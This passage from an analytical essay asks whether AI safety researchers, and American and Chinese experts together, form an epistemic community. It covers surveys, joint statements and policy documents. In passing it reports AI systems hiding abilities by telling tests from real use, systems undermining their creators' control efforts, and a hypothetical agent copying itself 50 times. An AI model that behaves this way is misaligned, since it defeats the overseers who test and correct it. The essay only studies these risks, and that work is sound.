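Belfield (2020) made an early version of the claim in *Activism by the AI Community*. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compared AI researchers with the nuclear experts Adler had studied, and pointed to the AI researchers' campaigns. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter on autonomous weapons. Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew its contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven, after 3,000 employees protested the work. Belfield also considered five conditions that Cross had said make experts persuasive, such as access to decision makers and a coalition more cohesive than its competitors. He judged that the conditions held, though he was unsure whether the cohesion would last.

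Belfield counted campaigners, students and some technology workers, so his community was much larger than AI safety. He also stated, but did not show, that its members shared causal beliefs and standards of validity. His other explanation for the campaigns, the bargaining power of scarce employees, fits the Google case better than expertise does. Google's managers presumably understood the contract well enough, but they could not easily replace the people who objected to it.

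Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a study of the narrower group in 2024. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They describe an imagined recruit who joins a student group, chooses a career with the forums' concerns in mind, takes a job at a technology company and reads safety papers in the evening. Members go on to work in companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them continuing influence over how people talk about AI.

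This is good evidence of a network with its own culture, and people with that much informal contact would score high on Cross's measures of cohesion. But Ahmed and her colleagues used "epistemic community" to mean a group with clear shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, which covers two parts of Haas's definition but leaves out causal beliefs and the policy enterprise. They were also wary of the field's growing influence, and critics can overestimate how united the people they disagree with are.

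Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, applied the theory to the United States and China and found "many of the attributes" of an epistemic community, although great-power rivalry limited its influence. Having many of the attributes does not quite meet Haas's definition, which requires all four kinds of shared belief.

### Values that opponents share

AI safety experts have a common reason to act. They think advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that few things matter more than preventing this. Ahmed and her colleagues trace this outlook largely to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that people today should give heavy weight to the interests of future generations.

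Wanting to prevent human extinction doesn't distinguish AI safety researchers from their opponents, who want that too. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's long-running interview podcast. They paired optimists about existential risk with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. Only 11 per cent of the root disagreements were about values, although values made up nearly 17 per cent of the premises. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks people overstate the danger, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence.

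AI safety experts more likely differ from others in their priorities, in particular how much they would give up now to reduce a risk that may never materialise. Researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, often object to this trade-off. Their objection suggests that the safety experts share a principled belief, so the field probably meets this part of the definition.

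### What experts expect to happen

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, is a significant threat. Its evidence includes a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most respondents gave a lower figure. They might still agree that somebody should work on the problem, but that would be a much weaker consensus than the one on chlorine and ozone.

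*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a more direct question in the same survey, about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, received a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* on the survey that seemingly unimportant changes in wording affect the answers. The answers also depend on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent.

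For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own, so they had a fair chance to reach the kind of refined consensus Haas had in mind. They largely agreed that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI had the most responsibility to act. But they disagreed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, and misalignment and dangerous capabilities were among the more disputed risks. When each expert chose three top worries, the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27 per cent.

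The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the experts' median was far lower and depended on how fast AI advanced. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into action before the death toll could get that high.

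*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | 1,321 people who answered this question | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
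| Field | 111 AI experts | Are catastrophic risks from advanced AI generally overstated? | 43% agreed |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, each rating only the risks they knew about | Chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, if policies stay as they are | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Standing panel of AI experts | Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

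These numbers are not comparable enough to show that one group is ten times as worried as another. In the third row, a financial loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. Some of the experts in that row were also volunteers, who may worry more than their colleagues.

The best defence of the field is that most of these respondents are not AI safety experts. An epistemic community may be a minority within a larger discipline, as the Keynesians were among economists. Field's results support this to some extent. When respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers also share a vocabulary that outsiders lack. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different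 goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves. But the sample contained only about ten safety researchers, and most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which alone may explain their similarity.

Haas's definition requires shared beliefs about what causes a problem, so a shared fear of the result is not enough. In the same survey, safety researchers were only slightly more inclined than the others to believe that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in advanced AI, with an average of 3.71 against about 3.35. They agreed much more clearly that the danger was serious than that it came from such drives. The podcast interviews show a similar pattern, although the guests are a mixed group. Koçak and colleagues sorted the arguments about existential risk by causal mechanism and found more than 30 on each side. The most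 common pessimistic argument, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans, came from only 12 speakers.

Other experts reject the causal story altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces that story to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. In Wiener's account, the danger comes from the machine's abilities, whatever its users intend. Researchers who study present harms focus instead on the companies that build AI and the institutions that use it on people. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society over decades, roughly as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They expected people to keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means,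 and preferred to make society more resilient rather than restrict the technology.

A community can survive criticism, as the ozone scientists did. But chemists outside the ozone community could check its claims and mostly came to accept them. LeCun and Narayanan, by contrast, are themselves experts on AI, and a minister has as much reason to listen to them as to anyone in AI safety.

### How to show that something will not happen

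AI safety experts have actual systems to experiment on, which nuclear strategists did not, but Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the safety experts do not yet have adequate standards of validity. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and they measure its average performance, whereas safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even rarely or under pressure. A system that behaves well 99.9 per cent of the time has an excellent average score, but its behaviour in the other 0.1 per cent may be what matters for safety.

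Navaie checked ten published papers for five good practices. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and one met his standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small and he coded it alone, but the upper bound of his confidence interval for the rate of independent verification is still below 28 per cent. He proposes a code of eight principles, under which a major safety claim would need at least one hostile replication by another team.

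A field that needs such a code may still have shared standards, because Haas required members to share tests but did not require the tests to be good. If nearly every paper admits its limitations and none has had an outside check, the researchers may share a standard that is too low. The differences in practice between specialisms are stronger evidence of disunity. All four papers on attacking models or making them robust reported worst-case results, and none of the six on other subjects did. Researchers who apply such different tests will find it hard to settle an argument about whether a system is safe.

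Some of this comes from the field's origins. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. Good ideas can spread quickly on a forum, but readers there have no particular duty to check them.

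### Stop, test or race

In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed the best-known agreement on policy among AI experts, a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement doesn't specify what anyone should do.

On a generous reading, AI safety researchers share a policy enterprise, because Haas defined one as a set of practical problems, and keeping advanced AI under control is such a problem. But he applied the definition more strictly when he excluded the central bankers, who, much like AI safety experts, agreed about the danger but not about what to do.

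Some researchers want to stop the development of superintelligence. The proposed treaty would prevent anyone from building it prematurely, and a public statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted the signatures from leading AI companies. Six current employees of Anthropic had signed, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, and none of them belonged to the corporate leadership. Some employees may have agreed with the statement but kept quiet for fear of their employers. But Haas expected members of an epistemic community to put their convictions before their careers, so this explanation does little to show that the field is one.

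Others, including Anthropic's founders, have long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, and other signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the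 movement that helped to create it.

The two sides disagree about cause and effect as well as tactics, since they dispute whether a cautious company makes the race safer or merely faster. Haas's category of causal beliefs includes beliefs about what a given policy would do about a problem, so the split counts against the field on causal beliefs as well as on policy.

The signatories do not form an epistemic community of their own either. Rumman Chowdhury, who is best known for work on the present harms of AI, signed the statement. So did Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Although the name is odd for this group, the signatories fit what Haas's table of groups calls a bureaucratic coalition, whose members share an aim but neither values nor causal beliefs.

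An official reading about AI safety in 2026 would find advice to stop the technology, to test it more carefully and to build it before somebody worse does. Someone who considers these researchers an epistemic community could point out that Adler counted his arms control experts as one despite their split over Safeguard in 1969. But those experts had first agreed on a programme, which a new official in 1961 could learn in a weekend.

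### Movement, profession or several communities

"Profession" fits AI safety least well of the alternative labels. The field has no common training or qualification, and its members and critics dispute the knowledge that a profession would treat as settled.

"Social movement" fits better, because the field as a whole is united more by its values than by its account of causes. Nolan and Kalish both call it a movement, and its student groups and open letters are typical of one. But the label is unfair to the many members who run experiments and publish results that others could check, even if few people have checked them.

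AI safety is probably best described as a movement that contains several small and partly rival epistemic communities. One candidate is the people who think nobody can yet build a superintelligence safely and therefore want a treaty to prevent it. Another is the researchers who test models for dangerous abilities and want companies and governments to act on the results. Each group has a causal story, a way of arguing and a policy that follows from them. Most of the communities in the 1992 studies were very small, so a field of thousands is unlikely to be a single epistemic community. To confirm this description, someone would have to apply Haas's research method to each group separately.

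### What would make them withdraw

To apply Haas's withdrawal test to AI safety, we need people to say in advance what evidence would undermine their causal beliefs. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried something close to this with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what each of several hypothetical test results would imply. One question was how likely AI progress would be to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Recording people's answers lets others check whether they change their minds when the result arrives.

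Predictions about what AI can do are the easiest to check. In a survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that any AI would complete four times out of five by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR announced a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. This gave anyone relying on slow progress reason to reconsider. The same experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, which they took to mean AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, was 2050.

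Epoch AI, a research institute, scored the predictions for 2025 of a group made up largely of junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI. Their median forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is to their credit, but someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether people will lose control of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. If the two groups differ about extinction, their similar accuracy on near-term questions gives no reason to prefer either view.

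The belief about control is harder to test, because an advanced system might hide its faults. Navaie notes that an apparent pass may itself be a sign of deception. If misbehaviour in a test also confirms the danger, then, as with the nuclear strategists, no test result could oblige a worried researcher to give up the belief.

In principle, one team could train a hidden aim into some models and not others, and a second team could try to tell which was which. If the second team kept succeeding, even with models trained to deceive it, then finding no hidden aim in a new model would be some evidence that it had none. A researcher who had agreed to the procedure beforehand and still dismissed that evidence would be like the whaling campaigner whose position no survey of whales could change. However, the test models would have to be about as capable as the ones people fear, and a method that works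 on today's systems might fail on their successors.

The sceptics should also say what evidence would change their minds. LeCun's case, as Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, depends on AI improving gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, so he could say how fast would be too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor could say how quickly businesses would have to adopt AI for the two of them to stop calling it a normal technology. These conditions are easier to state than those of the worried researchers, because they can be checked without looking inside an AI system.

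## How far American and Chinese experts agree about AI risks

The American field of AI safety may contain several rival epistemic communities, but an expert in Beijing could still belong to one of them. Since 2023, prominent AI researchers in the United States and China have signed several joint statements about catastrophic risk, which makes them a promising case of a transnational community. However, they may have signed for different reasons, and members of an epistemic community must also share causal beliefs and standards of validity.

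### The joint statements

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction, is the most famous statement and the least specific. Its vagueness suited the organisers, who wanted to make it widely known that many experts were worried. In The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The Chinese signers included Ya-Qin Zhang, a professor at Tsinghua University and former president of the technology company Baidu, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

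The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of leading scientists from China and the West, have produced much fuller statements. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signers in Beijing proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
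- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross these lines.

Six months later in Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for developers of the most capable systems to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe. At the next meeting, in Shanghai, the experts were more worried about existing systems. The *Special Edition* (2025) of a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, notes that earlier IDAIS statements had placed most of the risk in the future.

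The London statement of April 2026 is mostly about people misusing AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) prints it in Chinese and English. The signers feared that AI would let far more people attack hospitals, power grids and water supplies, and later design dangerous pathogens. They mentioned losing control of AI only near the end, as one of the risks to prepare for.

Two other texts from 2025 make very different recommendations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) sets out areas of technical research that experts broadly agree are valuable. The other text, described in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, calls for a halt to superintelligence. More than 1,000 experts and public figures signed it at the start, and it had over 130,000 signatures by February 2026,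 according to Fudan University.

| Text | Some American and Chinese participants | What they feared | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Hendrycks; Zhang, Zeng | Extinction, with no cause given | A global priority |
| IDAIS Oxford, 2023 | Stuart Russell (Berkeley); Zhang, Andrew Yao (Tsinghua) | Uncontrolled development of advanced AI | A third of AI research budgets for safety; shutdown of systems that cross red lines |
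| IDAIS Beijing, 2024 | Russell; Yao, Xue Lan (Tsinghua) | Misuse, and loss of control as AI nears or passes human intelligence | Five red lines; registration of large models; access to markets only for countries that enforce the rules |
| IDAIS Venice, 2024 | Sam Bowman (Anthropic); Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) | Misuse and loss of control before anyone has the science to prevent them | Emergency plans; safety cases; ways to verify other states' claims |
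| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Russell, Max Tegmark (MIT); Xue, Zhang | Untrustworthy systems and poor means of testing and controlling them | More research on both |
| IDAIS Shanghai, 2025 | Hendrycks; Yao, Xue | AI that deceives people and escapes their control | Assurances from developers; verifiable red lines; AI that is safe by design |
| Superintelligence call, 2025 | Russell; Yao, Zhang | Economic upheaval, lost liberties, loss of control, extinction | No superintelligence without broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
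| IDAIS London, 2026 | Russell; Yao, Zhang | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors | Tests before release; controls on access; screening of DNA orders |

According to the list of signers in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, 47 people signed at least one of the first three IDAIS statements, and 11 signed all three. Four of the 11 worked mainly in China, and three worked for organisations that support the dialogues. Epistemic communities are often this small, so the group's size doesn't prevent it from being one. But the eight statements are weaker evidence of agreement than they might seem, because they partly record the same few people agreeing again.

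These people are also unusual. Yao taught at Princeton and Zhang worked for years at Microsoft, so they may have formed some of their views in America rather than independently in China. The most famous Western signers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, work in Canada. Only one of the 47, Bowman, came from a leading American AI company, while the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing. If agreement between the two countries has to include the people who build the most advanced systems, the American side is barely represented.

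### The same rule for different reasons

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed the Beijing statement, told Silicon UK that he had found "remarkable agreement" about the red lines. Futurism complained that the Venice statement was fairly vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. Both can be right, because experts can agree to forbid something without explaining why it is dangerous.

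Signers may support the ban on self-copying for different reasons. One may worry that an AI system that could copy itself might resist being switched off. Another may be thinking of malicious software that spreads through a country's networks, and a third may want the state to know what is running on its computers. They can agree on the rule, much as supporters of stability and supporters of American advantage agreed on the ABM Treaty, but they may disagree about cases the rule does not settle. For example, if a programmer tells an AI agent to finish a job however it likes, and it starts 50 copies of itself, it is unclear whether the programmer gave "explicit human approval".

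*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements that let us compare the signers' reasons. Bengio told the US Senate that people might give an AI a goal that implies keeping itself running. If they specified the goal badly and the system was powerful enough, it could exploit the mistake, and people might get only a few chances to correct it. Zeng thought humans were the main obstacle to coexisting with a superintelligence. He wrote that it might regard humans as humans regard ants, and that if people cannot treat other forms of life kindly, it would have little reason to treat people kindly.

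Both men signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, but their explanations call for different work. If Bengio is right, engineers have to learn to specify goals and contain mistakes before systems become too powerful. Zeng's explanation puts more weight on how people behave and on the moral character of the machines. When he endorsed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026, he wrote that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting" from AI as well as from people. The phrase comes from the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that someone who truly knows what is right will do it. Many Western safety researchers, by contrast, fear that an AI could understand human values perfectly and not care about them.

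Wasil and Durgin also found Chinese statements much closer to Bengio's. In 2020 Fang Binxing, a leading Chinese computer security expert, described machines that might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Some Chinese experts therefore accept the causal account of how people could lose control of AI, and at least one of them set it out before the current wave of AI. But Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for people who acknowledged extreme risks, and did not try to describe the debate about how likely these were. Their examples show that such views exist in both countries, but not how common they are.

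The later IDAIS statements contain more testable claims. In Shanghai, the signers stated that some current systems had shown "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". In London, they predicted that non-state actors with very limited means would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. If this has not happened by the spring of 2027, the signers should have to explain why, and Haas's withdrawal test depends on predictions that can fail in this way. But people can agree on this prediction without agreeing about whether AI will develop aims of its own, since even rival governments can both fear terrorists with better tools.

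The two 2025 texts conflict less than they appear to. Anyone who wants to halt superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe must also want research that could produce that agreement, and much of that research is on the Singapore list. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing the risk of losing control. However, a researcher can work on every item in the document while opposing any halt. Scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the 2025 conference while their companies were trying to build more powerful systems as quickly as they could. The contributors agreed on a set of technical problems to work on, but not on what governments should do in the meantime.

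### A common body of evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to an agreed account of the evidence. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Bengio chairs it. Stephen Clare, one of its lead writers, recalled in China Daily that officials had many questions about AI and little consensus about the technical facts. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concentrates on risks at the frontier of what AI can do and leaves out subjects such as bias and copyright. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society.

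More than 100 experts contributed, including several who disagree about the main danger. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, though both consider AI a normal technology. Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang were also senior advisers. People with such different views can work together because the writers only have to set out the evidence and the gaps in it. For example, they report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can more easily go unnoticed. A reader can accept that finding and still think extinction is a remote possibility.

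The organisers deliberately kept policy out of the report. Countries and international organisations nominated members of an expert panel, which "provided technical feedback only", and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. Under a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. The contributors therefore have a knowledge base but no policy enterprise, which in Haas's scheme makes them closer to a profession than to an epistemic community. Leaving policy out may have been necessary to get so many governments to take part, though by Haas's 2004 argument the distance from politics is also a strength.

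China nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition, and the United States apparently did not, although an official from the US Department of Commerce had been on the panel for the 2025 edition. The published list names 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, but not the United States. The list may be incomplete, because it begins with the word "including". But its 32 names are enough to account for the "over 30 countries and international organisations" that Bengio and colleagues mention, and *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a critical commentary by Equitable Futures, reported that the American government had refused to back the report.

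American experts stayed involved in the second edition, which researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT helped to write. Its reviewers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese AI company. The report is therefore better evidence of what American and European researchers accept than of what Chinese industry accepts. Yao and Zhang advised on the report, which gives it some standing among Chinese scientists, but both were already among the most frequent signers of the joint statements.

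### What the policy documents have in common

Diplomacy may have shaped the wording of joint statements. Studying documents written for domestic readers avoids this problem. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages, including laws, draft laws, standards and company papers but excluding international declarations. The researchers marked 430 passages about risks or ways of governing them. Two of them separately graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion.

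They found strong overlap on the risks from unreliable systems and from systems that give users too little information about how they work. Overlap was moderate on bias, weak cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities and some other risks, and weak only on privacy. Experts in the two countries agreed less about remedies. Both favoured consulting many groups and using AI itself to improve safety, but they differed considerably on liability, risk assessment and what companies should disclose.

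The category of "dangerous capabilities" matters most for an epistemic community, because American and Chinese officials both worried about them but did not share a model of how the harm would come about. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, had begun testing whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content, together with gambling and pornography. In his 2023 executive order, President Biden asked how much AI would add to what someone could already do with the internet. A chatbot that repeats a textbook recipe would fail a test for forbidden content, though it might add almost nothing to a terrorist's abilities. A system that never mentions a forbidden chemical but corrects a novice's laboratory mistakes could pass that test and be far more dangerous.

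Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades human control, but much more discussion of it in the American documents. This difference is some of the best evidence against a shared causal model, because Siddiqui had reason to look for agreement. He works for the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS, and he signed the Venice statement.

The study's sources are also unbalanced. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, while nearly half of the 241 Chinese passages came from companies. The study therefore largely compares American officials with Chinese businesses. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both governments' positions have changed since then, so the study, though a useful record of 2024, is a poor guide to what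 American and Chinese policies now have in common.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

Differences in language may hide some disagreement. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which usually means protection from accidents, and "security", which usually means protection from enemies. In the Chinese version of the London statement, it appears in the terms for AI safety research, national security, cybersecurity, biosafety, biosecurity and memory-safe programming languages. The surrounding words often make the meaning clear, but the usual phrase for "AI safety" can equally mean "AI security".

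Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security". The Chinese technical committee TC260 issued basic requirements for generative AI services, which Siddiqui and colleagues call "Safety Requirements" and Wasil and Durgin call "Security Requirements". Either translation fits. The requirements call for caution with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, as an AI safety researcher might. They also treat content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system as a main *anquan* risk, and providers must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row. When Chinese companies revised a set of voluntary promises in 2025, the English title became "AI Security and Safety Commitments", which uses both words.

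The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who calls for more AI *anquan* could be worried about an AI system escaping human control, a foreign hacker, or a chatbot that says politically unacceptable things. The official may well fear all three and see no need to separate them. English is becoming less clear too. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

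The English and Chinese versions of the London statement also differ in other ways. The English text defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities able and willing to misuse AI, while the Chinese text defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private contractor who hacks on a government's orders would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. This could matter if the two countries ever tried to carry out the statement, since Washington has often accused Beijing of using such contractors. The English text also puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese text has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These figures are plainly rhetorical, but similar discrepancies in a treaty would cause trouble.

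"Control" is nearly as ambiguous. In July 2026 Xi Jinping warned publicly about loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) over AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to superintelligence, included the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was more cautious in DigiChina's *Forum*. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", and depending on the context they may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Arcesati thought Xi's words might show a new worry about unpredictable systems, but that it was unclear whether Chinese leaders feared misalignment as the international AI safety community understands it.

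### Chinese doubts

Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, recalled that when Chinese models lagged behind, the country's decision makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. They thought regulating applications was enough, and the risk of extinction seemed less imminent or substantial to them than to some Western researchers. Lu attributed the recent change partly to better Chinese models and partly to a wish for credibility abroad. If she is right, some of the new agreement results from China's position in the industry and might have come about without persuasion by experts.

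Some Chinese scholars question the ideas behind the Western debate. Researchers at Fudan University identified several assumptions in current thinking about AI risk, including that AI develops along a continuous path from narrow to general to superintelligent systems. Much of the case for halting superintelligence assumes something like this path, because people need to know roughly what they are halting and when it might arrive. A scholar who doubts the path could still support strict rules for existing systems.

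Others accept the danger but distrust the Americans who warn about it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong discusses Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected institutions early access to its Mythos model, a decision the company presented as responsible. American experts have similar doubts about Chinese assurances, and ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) summarised the position in its headline: "They each see the other as the problem". This distrust need not divide the scientists, because the Venice signers wanted methods for verifying developers' and states' claims so that nobody would have to rely on promises.

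American and Chinese experts disagree more deeply about who should make the rules. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) came from a programme led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. The contributors included Chinese companies and universities and experts from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, but nobody from an American university or AI company. They wanted a system centred on the United Nations, with equal access to AI for all countries, and they criticised export controls as zero-sum thinking. Several American safety researchers favour these controls to slow China down or to give cautious American companies more time. These researchers may agree with every one of the Beijing red lines, but their policy enterprise differs sharply from Zeng's on this question.

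### Writing and testing together

Joint research is better evidence of a shared causal model than joint signatures, since co-authors have to agree on an argument as well as a conclusion. In May 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Zhang, Xue, Russell and others published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in the journal *Science*. They argued that companies were racing to build systems that could act on their own, that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably pursue the right goals, and that people could lose control of them irreversibly. They proposed more spending on safety and stronger oversight. The article contains values, a causal account and a policy based on that account, so it comes closer to Haas's definition than any of the short statements. Most of the co-authors had already been signing those statements.

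The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, provides evidence from outside this circle. In 2025 it published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI, and an accompanying study of 18 leading models. The researchers looked for signs of strategic deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and several other dangers, and set warning levels and red lines for them. A laboratory that tests for deception has gone further than one whose director signs a statement about it. Concordia AI notes that the framework resembles those of AI developers elsewhere. Concordia is not a neutral judge, because it helped write the framework, but the list of dangers supports the comparison.

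The tests also suggest that some Chinese researchers are adopting American researchers' standards of validity, at least for loss of control. These standards may still be too weak, as they often are in the American field. If a team in Shanghai and a team in California separately tested the same model and agreed on whether it had crossed a red line, they would show that they judge evidence in the same way. If they disagreed, they would at least learn whether they meant the same thing by the red lines their colleagues signed in Beijing.

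## Whether such a community could influence Washington and Beijing

Researchers in Shanghai and California could judge AI systems exactly the same way and still have no effect on their governments. Some writers think the two governments' rivalry will lead them to sideline the experts. Others hope that experts can do for AI roughly what the arms controllers did for nuclear weapons. A more modest proposal is for each country's experts to try to persuade their own government and learn what they can from the other country's experts.

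### Rivalry as an obstacle

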